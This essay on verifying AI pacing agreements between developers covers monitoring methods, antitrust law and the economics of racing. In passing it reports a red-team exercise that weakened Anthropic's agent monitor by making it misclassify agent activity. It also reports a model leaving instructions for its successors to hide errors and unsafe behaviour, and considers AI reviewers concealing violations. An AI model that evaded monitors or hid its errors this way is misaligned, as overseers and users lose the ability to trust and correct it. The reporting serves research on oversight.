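"Racing to Ruin" models two firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each is very slow to detect that the other has stopped, there can be an equilibrium in which both race forever, because the news would arrive too late to make stopping first worthwhile. If detection is fast enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Under certain conditions, how far they go past the stopping point guaranteed under perfect information is at most proportional to the average detection delay, so halving the delay halves this upper limit.

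### Five ways to check

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Secrets it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models, training records and how staff use AI | Anything outside the agreed scope | Potentially almost everything | Pilots since March 2026 |
| Accounting for computing power | Large training runs | Small experiments and better methods | The size and timing of projects | Developers have records, but no common rules |
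| Checks in chips and data centres | Where chips are and perhaps what they are doing | Chips that nobody has declared | A lot for inspections, less for some automatic checks | Inspections are possible now; many automatic checks need research |
| Reporting duties | Whatever a company must declare | False or vague answers | Only what is in the report | Some already in law |
| Whistleblower protection | Secret projects and false reports | Projects that few people know about | Little, if the channel is secure | Easy to set up |

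### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators working inside a developer have found problems they would probably have missed from outside. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made the system much less likely to check that activity. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

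The investigation at OpenAI that summer shows how much outside investigators depend on access. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, planned to spend two days there and needed six. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

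Both visits examined safety controls, not whether anyone was developing AI too fast. Charnock and colleagues treat checks on pacing commitments as a possible later use. To make those checks, an evaluator would need to see training plans and computing records, including those for projects the company hadn't mentioned. OpenAI's present arrangement with Apollo Research would make this difficult. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That rule would probably discourage an employee who knew about a secret training run from contacting Apollo.

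METR has better terms at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of outside assessment, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

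These terms are promising for a pacing agreement because an evaluator can see confidential information and publish only its conclusion. Anthropic lists computing and training information as examples of what it won't make public, and these are what rivals would most want to check. METR could examine the records and report only that Anthropic was within the agreed limit. Competition law also restricts what rivals may tell each other directly, so they would need an intermediary anyway.

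Developers worry that evaluators will overhear things outside the scope of their work and take them to a competitor. Company laptops, separate rooms, supervision and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival all reduce this risk. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to move straight to a competitor.

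Evaluators also have to report soon enough for rivals to respond. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence and a detailed public report at least every quarter. In the fast-industry example above, quarterly reports should be frequent enough at a 10% hazard, but barely so at 5%, since a company could start cheating the day after a report came out. Evaluators would be more useful if they could alert the other parties to a serious breach immediately instead of waiting for the next report.

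### Counting computing power

Training a frontier model takes so much computing that large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to measure. An agreement could limit the total number of calculations in a run or how fast a group of chips can perform them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), it would also have to specify which chips it covers. The paper considers only specialised AI chips, not ordinary processors or gaming hardware.

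To verify an agreement, American developers could start with records they already keep. They buy much of their computing from outside suppliers, so an auditor could compare a developer's own figures with the suppliers' invoices. Google, for example, knows how much computing it sells to Anthropic. But an invoice doesn't show whether Anthropic used the chips to serve customers or to train a model.

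A developer can also learn little about its rivals' new ideas from their computing records. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations in two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. A cluster that small is practically undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheat would eventually need a lot of computing power to find out which ones work at scale.

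Scher suggests that inspectors review the code for large training runs and look for undeclared methods. A company could still invent a method in secret, but it would have trouble using it on the biggest computers. The review would expose some of a developer's most valuable secrets, so Scher would have software do most of it and show human inspectors only the possible violations.

An AI reviewer would itself have to be trustworthy. It might misunderstand the code, fall for a developer's trick, or even help to hide a violation. UA.News reports that, during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its successors to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

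### Checks on the chips themselves

An inspector can visit a data centre and count the chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible today. But they take a lot of work and leave the time between them unmonitored. The same paper cites a more ambitious audit, with short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who described it think it isn't yet feasible.

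Response times could also help to prove where chips are. A trusted computer at a known location sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this technique as novel but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. Video inspections fall in between. The timing technique could reveal that someone had moved a chip to another country, but not what the chip was doing.

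It is hard for a developer to find out how a rival uses its AI chips, partly because rivals may not trust each other's monitoring equipment. If an American company supplied the device that watched a Chinese data centre, China might suspect it of spying, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint the data going in and out of a group of AI chips without needing a processor that both sides trust. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a larger body of data. In principle, a developer could later open its records and show that they matched the codes. This would produce raw evidence of how the chips were used, but someone would still have to work out whether that use broke the agreement.

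Scher also considers restricting chips to running approved models. The closest precedent is copy protection on films and software, which people have often bypassed.

### Reports and whistleblowers

Some reporting duties already exist. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. Neither duty covers how fast a company is developing AI, but a legislature could add that requirement.

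Developers can also report their progress voluntarily. OpenAI has published data on how its models' perplexity has changed over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. If perplexity became the industry's measure of progress, as OpenAI suggests, rivals could compare OpenAI's later claims with this record. They would also need someone to confirm that the record included every internal model.

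Scher suggests having at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that the company is doing no forbidden research. This is easy to do, and it might catch a company whose managers had been careless. It wouldn't stop a company determined to cheat, which could choose signatories who knew nothing about the research.

Someone who knows of a violation might report it. Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the best ways to find secret projects. Whistleblowers need a secure channel and protection from retaliation, and financial rewards also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

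A private pacing agreement might not produce any penalties from which to reward whistleblowers. Breaking it might not be illegal either, so an employee who reported a breach could lack the legal protection that people who report crimes have. The companies could write such protection into the agreement and set aside money for rewards. Whistleblowing may also become less useful as AI agents do more of the research, because fewer people will know what a project involves.

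### Telling a breach from a false alarm

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers race permanently once any cheating is detected. That would be dangerous if checks were imperfect, because a false alarm could start the race. If the parties checked each other every month and an honest company had a 2% chance of failing each check, it would have a 52% chance of failing at least one within three years.

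A sign of a violation should lead to an investigation before anyone retaliates. A sudden improvement in a model's test scores, for example, could mean that its developer had broken the agreement, or that the tests were poor. Scher would treat such a result only as a reason to investigate. Investigators would have to work fast, because a company that had broken the agreement would keep gaining an advantage in the meantime.

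Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his paper is about enforcing a halt to frontier research. Pacing would be harder to check in one respect, because an inspector would have to decide whether a model had improved more than the agreement allows, whereas any unexplained improvement is suspicious under a halt.

### Between companies and between countries

OpenAI and Anthropic could use most of these methods soon. Both already use the same evaluator, METR, and are subject to the same federal law. They could let METR or another auditor compare their computing records with suppliers' invoices, and give employees a safe way to report cheating. A government could make all this compulsory and punish anyone who lied. None of this requires new chips, but both companies would have to give evaluators wider access than OpenAI does now.

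An agreement between the United States and China would have to account for the possibility that either government could help its developers cheat. It is hard to imagine Beijing letting an American evaluator work at DeepSeek, or Washington letting a Chinese one work at OpenAI. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

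Rival states have agreed to monitoring before. Arms control treaties from the 1970s onwards allowed the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to watch each other by satellite and other technical means, and forbade them to interfere with each other's monitoring. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member country can request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, which cannot refuse, though no country has yet requested one. The International Atomic Energy Agency limits its routine inspections to agreed points within declared nuclear facilities, which helps to protect industrial secrets.

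For AI, verification would most likely combine inspections and location checks at declared data centres with espionage to find undeclared ones. The checks that the United States is considering for exported chips would be a useful trial. Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem. A government could hide a small data centre and use it for research, but it would struggle to hide one large enough to train a frontier model. A treaty limiting large training runs would therefore be much easier to verify than one limiting research.

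That advantage may not last. A secret project currently needs skilled researchers, who might talk or whose absence someone might notice. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world do work relevant to the frontier. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model, so an agreement would be easier to check if governments made it before then.

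## Does competition law allow rivals to slow down together?

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic could reliably check each other's training runs, an agreement to slow down might be illegal. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and the two companies would be agreeing to compete less at building better AI.

The legal problem arises when one company's restraint depends on another's, which is also when restraint is most likely to last. A company that slows down alone doesn't have this problem, and every pause described earlier was one company's decision about its own models.

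### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal law from 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has limited the ban to unreasonable restraints. Courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways.

US courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement existed, the companies can't defend it by showing that it did no harm or that they meant well. The Justice Department can also prosecute the executives responsible, who may go to prison.

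Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason", and plaintiffs seldom win. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies can then point to benefits for competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits.

Competition law usually treats an agreement to restrict output like price fixing. If steelmakers agree to make less steel, its price rises just as if they had agreed on the price. AI developers don't produce a fixed quantity of anything, but their customers pay for capability. A plaintiff can argue that developers who agree to improve their models more slowly are giving customers less for the same subscription.

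A 1969 case offers a partial precedent. The Justice Department accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors of agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, partly by deciding together when to install it. The carmakers settled, so no court ruled on the theory. AI developers could also argue that courts condemn outright only the kinds of agreement they know well, and that a slowdown for safety is new to them. That argument is important because, according to the law firm Holland & Knight, no safety justification is likely to save an agreement that a court classes as a "naked" output restriction, meaning one whose sole purpose is to restrict production.

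The rule of reason would give the developers only limited help. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, on the grounds that cut-price engineering would be dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. On that reasoning, OpenAI couldn't defend a joint slowdown by showing that it would save lives. It would have to show that the slowdown made competition work better, perhaps because customers can't judge for themselves how safe a model is.

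### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

| Agreement | How a court would probably treat it | What would lower the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a safety finding | Judge it by its effects, probably favourably | Leaving out prices, customers and launch dates |
| Adopting a common test | Judge it by its effects | Letting each company decide how to act on the results |
| Delaying a release together | Perhaps condemn it outright | Tying the delay to a particular repair |
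| Capping the pace of capability | Quite likely condemn it outright | Having a government impose the cap |

Suppose Anthropic tells Google that a certain training method taught a model to hide its mistakes. Google can use this safety finding to correct its own training and still compete as hard as before. But if Anthropic adds that the problem will delay its next release from March to June, Google learns that it has three months to spare and may ease off. Sharing the delay could therefore help the two companies avoid competing.

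Rivals often write technical standards together, and a common test of AI models could increase competition by letting customers compare them. The main danger is that the companies will design the test to exclude a competitor. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit, the piping that protects wires, packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with recruits who voted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. A plastic conduit manufacturer sued and eventually won in the Supreme Court. Developers that keep their models on their own computers could do something similar by requiring that a company be able to switch off any model after release, because no openly downloadable model could meet that requirement.

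Joint delay is harder to defend. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks that a coordinated pause after a model fails a danger test could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily see it as an output restriction. The companies would have a better case if they held back their models only until they had jointly repaired a shared flaw, because the delay would then be part of a useful joint project.

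Putting an auditor between the companies, as Alaga and Schuett suggest, wouldn't necessarily make the pause legal. Courts can treat separate contracts with one intermediary as a single agreement if each company signs because it expects its rivals to sign too. Apple lost a case of this kind over e-books, even though each publisher had its own contract with Apple.

A cap on how fast capabilities advance would be the riskiest of the four, since it would restrict the main thing developers compete on and might have no end date. Holland & Knight contrast it with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable, which a court would view very differently. If the cap worked by limiting computing power, chipmakers could also complain that their biggest customers had agreed to buy less.

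OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it raises the same problem. Felstead points out that if OpenAI merely stopped competing, it would be acting alone. But it also promised assistance, on terms to be settled case by case, and the rival would presumably have to consent. The result might be an agreement between competitors to produce less, and whether that broke the law would depend on the details.

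### Slowing down without an agreement

American law lets a company slow down because it sees a rival slowing down, as long as each company decides for itself. Two developers could read published reports on each other's progress and each decide to hold back without breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act. This is roughly how the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model sustain pacing, since each responds to what the other does.

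Inviting a rival to join in is legally riskier. In 2004, Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a public call that it would end a price war if its competitor stopped pursuing its customers. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an unlawful invitation to collude, even though it didn't allege that the competitor had accepted. A developer that publicly offered to pause if its rivals did might face a similar complaint. It could answer that the offer concerned safety rather than prices, and that the public had good reason to hear it. But a cautious company lawyer would probably advise against making the offer, which may be one reason developers' safety policies contain so few conditional promises to pause.

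### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in northern California. The four pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. According to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow down together, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

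The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages, as Stan reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). American antitrust law triples the damages of private plaintiffs who win, so if ten million subscribers each proved a loss of $20, the companies would owe $600 million.

The plaintiffs don't deny the dangers of AI. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving private agreements control its safety. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But they argue, as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is very close to what the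 Supreme Court told the engineers.

The case rests on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. Amodei called for coordination on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed the same day. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. On 14 September, Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Stan, the plaintiffs argue that this sequence shows the companies knew coordination was legally risky and went ahead anyway.

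Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs date the coordination to July, when the leading developers supposedly signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure". That phrase appears in the employees' petition, which the companies didn't sign.

### Why an agreement is hard to prove

Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, plaintiffs must show that the companies committed themselves to a common plan. Similar behaviour or a shared opinion isn't enough. Since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible before plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents.

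The public statements are consistent with an agreement, but also with a more innocent explanation. Musk's "Dario is right" may only mean that he liked the essay. Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in safety, and Lehane's talks were apparently about safety cooperation in general. The companies also haven't behaved as if they had a pact. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 four days after the subscribers sued, and METR later found that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

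The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026) reports on a comparable case in the same court district, where Judge Noël Wise ruled in November that consumers could pursue a claim that three memory-chip makers had conspired to restrict supply. The chipmakers said that competitors in such markets naturally watch each other like hawks. Wise replied that the allegations were closer to "hawks flying in formation". The consumers allege that the companies cut production simultaneously and that prices rose 171.8% in a year.

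The AI subscribers can point to a public proposal to coordinate, but there is little sign of a coordinated slowdown. Even if they prove an agreement, they will have trouble showing how much better Claude or ChatGPT would have been without it.

The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to split off from it and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to let the company separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling was procedural, and the court does not appear to have decided yet whether the complaint is strong enough to continue.

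### Safe harbours and their gaps

Several existing laws and procedures protect cooperation between rivals, but they protect the sharing of information much better than a joint slowdown.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act encourages joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture by its effects, and a venture that notifies the government in time pays only actual damages, rather than triple, if it loses an antitrust suit. Joint safety tests could qualify. But Felstead notes that the Act expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. He suggests that Congress extend it to restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, provided they are temporary, transparent and open to review.

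Agency guidance would be quicker. The Justice Department and the FTC used to publish guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm, but withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal, so he may be open to new ones. A group of developers can also ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter" on whether it would object to their plan. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the two agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. But such guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so subscribers could still sue over a plan that the Justice Department didn't object to.

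Informal government approval offers companies even less protection. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known about the scheme. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity. So the White House's suggestion that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree on standards among themselves wouldn't be a defence if those standards broke the law.

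Only a statute can reliably stop private lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. This probably covers a warning that AI agents are breaking into websites, but it is less clear whether it covers one that a model deceives its testers. The act was also temporary, and Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in 2025.

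Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a similar exemption for AI companies. It would cover information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable reported in September that the proposal had been added to the annual defence bill. The exemption would make it legally safer to share incident reports, but as described it wouldn't protect companies that delayed a release together.

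The Defense Production Act could go further. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies, under government supervision, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. But a president would first have to determine that there is a direct threat to national defence, and Trump has said the warnings about AI are hoaxes.

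### Do developers need an exemption?

The strongest reason for an exemption is that fear of a lawsuit can stop cooperation that a court would have allowed. Felstead suggests this fear may be why OpenAI and Anthropic used only public models when they tested each other's systems in 2025. Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what is permitted. Holland & Knight think government engagement, and possibly legislation, would be important for a pacing agreement because existing protection is only partial.

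According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, Lehane says that OpenAI needs no waiver to work with rivals on safety and cites airlines as a precedent. Airlines do share safety information. But when the government wanted them to cut flights at Chicago's congested O'Hare airport in 2004, it used a statute that lets federal officials call airlines together to discuss reductions. The comparison therefore supports Lehane's claim for sharing safety findings but undercuts it for agreeing to slow down.

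Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. One pointed to the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that if courts let safety excuse harm to competition, companies would soon offer other social goals as excuses. A few disagreed, and one thought any explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance.

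Part of this dispute comes from treating all cooperation alike. Developers probably don't need an exemption to exchange accident reports or agree on a test, though a letter from the Justice Department would reassure them. To delay releases or cap progress together, they would need either an exemption or a law imposing the limit. A law seems better, because it would also bind companies that didn't want to join.

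### The European rules

European Union law is more explicit. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a common design for the filler neck of the tank that holds the cleaning fluid.

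The treaty also contains a general exception, which the Sherman Act lacks. An agreement can be legal if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The 2023 EU regulation on joint research that Felstead quotes is favourable to rivals who contribute complementary skills. A short pause to repair a shared flaw might meet the four conditions, but an open-ended cap would have difficulty meeting at least the last two.

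EU law can apply to American companies when an agreement affects European customers, so an exemption from Congress wouldn't fully protect OpenAI and Google.

### When is a safety pact a cartel?

Some critics think competition law should remain an obstacle to rivals slowing down together. Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, which sounded to him like "moat digging" because the companies seemed to want barriers against challengers. ProMarket mocked an earlier security alliance of large companies as the "AI Avengers", guarding civilisation from a risk they had created, and warned that the alliance might break section 1. The head of Cohere has used the word "cartel", and the state newspaper China Daily compared Amodei's plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

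A safety pact could protect its members by raising their rivals' costs. If a set of tests cost $50 million a year, OpenAI would spend about 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a developer with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Applying the tests only to the most capable models would spare small companies at first, but each would have to pay the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

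The effect on competition also depends on what the companies agree to limit. A cap on capability lets companies that are behind catch up with the leader, but under a cap on the rate of progress, the leader stays ahead for as long as the pact lasts if everyone improves at the same speed. Either way, a few executives could decide when everyone else gets more capable AI.

Defenders reply that developers lose by slowing down, as OpenAI says it did when it paused in September. That argument works for a company that pauses alone, but a joint pause is attractive because it removes the disadvantage. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives the critics some support, since it shows that firms that mostly take customers from each other can prefer to slow down together even when the danger is small. Their willingness to do so is therefore weak evidence that the danger is large.

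A better reply is that the leading developers are also asking for laws that would bind them. OpenAI, for example, supports several bipartisan proposals in Congress. But companies can shape laws as well as private agreements. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. The way to guard against this is to examine who writes the rules and what they cover.

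A genuine safety pact would be open to any developer on the same terms, much as the nuclear operators' institute includes the whole industry, and its limits would be set by people who don't profit from them. American law already gives some protection to standards organisations that are open, balance different interests and allow appeals, but that protection doesn't cover the companies taking part. The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning doesn't yet meet these criteria, because three competitors are designing it and its first assessments wouldn't cover Meta.

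The limits should apply only to dangerous capabilities and end when the danger does. Members should have no reason to discuss prices, customers or ordinary product plans. Keeping safety and commercial coordination separate is hard, because the records that show whether a rival is observing a pause would also help companies police a price cartel. Having an evaluator such as METR hold those records would reduce that risk.

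These features would make a pact less like a cartel, but they wouldn't necessarily make it legal. The engineers' society had tens of thousands of members and a safety argument, and it still lost. A law requiring developers to slow down would avoid this legal problem, since a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its rivals. But Ferguson's suspicion would still be warranted if the leading developers had drafted the law.

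## Does abundance remove the reason to compete?

Laws and inspections restrain developers that still want to win, but some people hope that advanced AI will make winning matter less. If automated research and production made everyone enormously rich, developers would have little reason to risk a disaster for a bigger share of the wealth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this argument to the United States and China in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect the two countries to compete by default, perhaps through sabotage, for a greater share of the world's resources or even power over the whole world. But a smaller share of a vast total could be more than either country should expect to get by trying to win. A century's worth of technological progress would more than double average incomes, and robots could raise them much further, with perhaps thousands of AI and robot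 assistants for each person.

The engineer Eric Drexler had made a similar case in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018). The title refers to Pareto improvements, changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off. His argument relies on diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further unit of a good adds less well-being than the one before. Drexler models this with a logarithm, so every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of well-being. In his 2024 version, published under the same title by AI Prospects, he gives the example that going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much well-being as going from $100 million to $200 million.

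Suppose two parties start with equal wealth and the total then grows. Each could settle for half of the new total or try to grab 90% of it. Drexler compares growth of 50% with growth by a factor of a thousand, and his logarithm gives these results (in natural logarithms, measured from the starting position):

| Growth of the total | Gain from half | Gain from 90% | Highest risk worth taking for 90% |
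|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| Tenfold | 2.30 | 2.89 | 20% |
| Thousandfold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8% |

The last column assumes that a party whose grab fails returns to where it started. With 50% growth, it should try for 90% even if the attempt is more likely to fail than succeed. With thousandfold growth, an 8% chance of failure is enough to deter it.

However, the extra gain from grabbing is 0.59 in every row, so a party that could safely take 90% would want it just as much in a rich world as in a poor one. Abundance discourages grabbing only when grabbing is risky, because there is more to lose.

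The growth also has to be very large. TIME's *We Need to Eradicate Zero-Sum Thinking in the Age of AI*, written at the technology company Cognizant, suggests that AI may finally end the belief that one person's gain is another's loss. But its evidence includes productivity gains of up to 37% among Cognizant's less experienced programmers. If the whole economy grew by 37%, the result would be closer to the table's first row than its last.

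### Racing compared with sharing

The argument is easier to judge if we include a risk of disaster. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a country can race or cooperate. If it races, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and if humanity survives, the country has a 65% chance of taking everything. If it cooperates, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving, in which case the country gets half.

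If value is proportional to wealth, the country should race:

- Racing is worth 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.52 of the total.
- Cooperating is worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 of the total.

Now let value be the logarithm of wealth, let the total be a million units, and count both defeat and disaster as zero:

- Racing is worth 0.52 × ln(1,000,000) = 0.52 × 13.8 ≈ 7.2.
- Cooperating is worth 0.95 × ln(500,000) = 0.95 × 13.1 ≈ 12.5.

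Cooperation is now clearly better than racing, because half of the total is worth 95% as much as all of it. Racing would be the worse choice even for a developer certain to win, since its expected value would be only 0.80 × 13.8, or about 11.1.

### How much of this is due to abundance?

Abundance removes less of the reason to compete than it seems to. The example gives defeat and disaster a value of zero, which is the logarithm of one, so both are equivalent to being left with a single unit. On that assumption, cooperation is better whenever the total is more than about 4.6 units.

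If one unit is a bare subsistence income, rich countries passed that point long ago. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, estimates that average pay has risen to about 20 times subsistence since the Industrial Revolution. Two equal countries at that level would have 40 units between them, and cooperating would already be worth 2.8, compared with 1.9 for racing. In this example, diminishing marginal utility and the danger of racing are enough to favour cooperation even without further growth.

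Abundance strengthens the case against racing. With 40 units, a country should still race if it is more than 96% sure of winning, but above about 81 units, it should not race however confident it is.

The example also assumes that the loser gets nothing of value. If the loser kept 1% of the total, or 10,000 units, racing would be worth 9.8, and if it kept 10%, racing would be worth 10.4. Both are still less than the 12.5 from cooperating, because racing is more likely to end in disaster. But if the loser kept 10% and racing were no more dangerous than cooperating, with a 95% chance of survival either way, racing would be worth 12.3, almost as much as cooperating.

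The value of wealth may level off even faster than the logarithm implies. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite US government guidance that puts people's relative risk aversion at 1.4. On this scale, 0 means that value is proportional to wealth, and 1 means that it grows with the logarithm of wealth. At 1.4, owning all million units is only about 0.1% better than owning half of them.

That figure describes people, though, and a company may behave differently. Investors with money in hundreds of companies can value a gain or loss at any one of them roughly in proportion to the money involved. If Anthropic's shareholders wanted it to maximise expected profits, it would compare 0.52 with 0.475, however large the total was. But a fund that owned equal stakes in Anthropic and its only rival would prefer the safer course, because it would get the same amount whoever won.

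The two sides also can't both have a 65% chance of winning. If one does, the other has a 35% chance, and racing is worth only 0.28 of the total to that weaker side. The weaker side should therefore prefer to cooperate, even if value is proportional to wealth. But if each side believes it is the favourite, both may race.

A country still gets half only if its rival cooperates too. If the rival races, a country that holds back may get nothing. Abundance can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but it doesn't create the trust that countries need to cooperate in one.

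### Prizes that don't grow

According to its abstract on PhilPeople, "The Mirage of Abundance" by the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues that AI can't create the kind of abundance that would secure social harmony, and that conflicts of interest and incentives to misuse AI would persist.

He draws on the economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term "positional good". Economists generally use the term for a good valued for rank or exclusivity, so that one party's gain is another's loss. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, returns to Hirsch's broader meaning, a scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. Tyssedal's examples are pristine nature, urban housing, attractive jobs and high status. More robots could increase the total number of houses, but not the number in the middle of Paris.

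Being first to build AGI is positional in both senses. Only one company can be first, and the people who run AI companies may want that distinction for its own sake. Political power is similar, since two governments can't both have the final say over the same question.

Suppose the leader in the worked example wants to rule alone and gets no satisfaction from sharing power. Without counting the satisfaction of ruling alone, racing is worth 7.2 and sharing is worth 12.5. Racing offers a 52% chance of ruling alone, so it becomes the better choice once that satisfaction is worth more than about 10.2 (0.52 × 10.2 ≈ 5.3, the difference between the two options). That is about three-quarters of the value of owning everything. Most people probably don't want power that badly, but those who do may be more likely to reach the top of governments and companies.

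Drexler concedes part of this. He thinks large differences in wealth could remain while everyone lived well. In his 2018 talk he imagined billionaires building starships while the global poor had only orbital spacecraft, and said he meant it seriously, provided production became capable enough. But he calls the value people place on power over others "problematic".

Competition for status could also move to goods that people now take for granted. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to shift towards a "relational sector", where customers value human involvement for its own sake. People would want some of these goods because they are exclusive.

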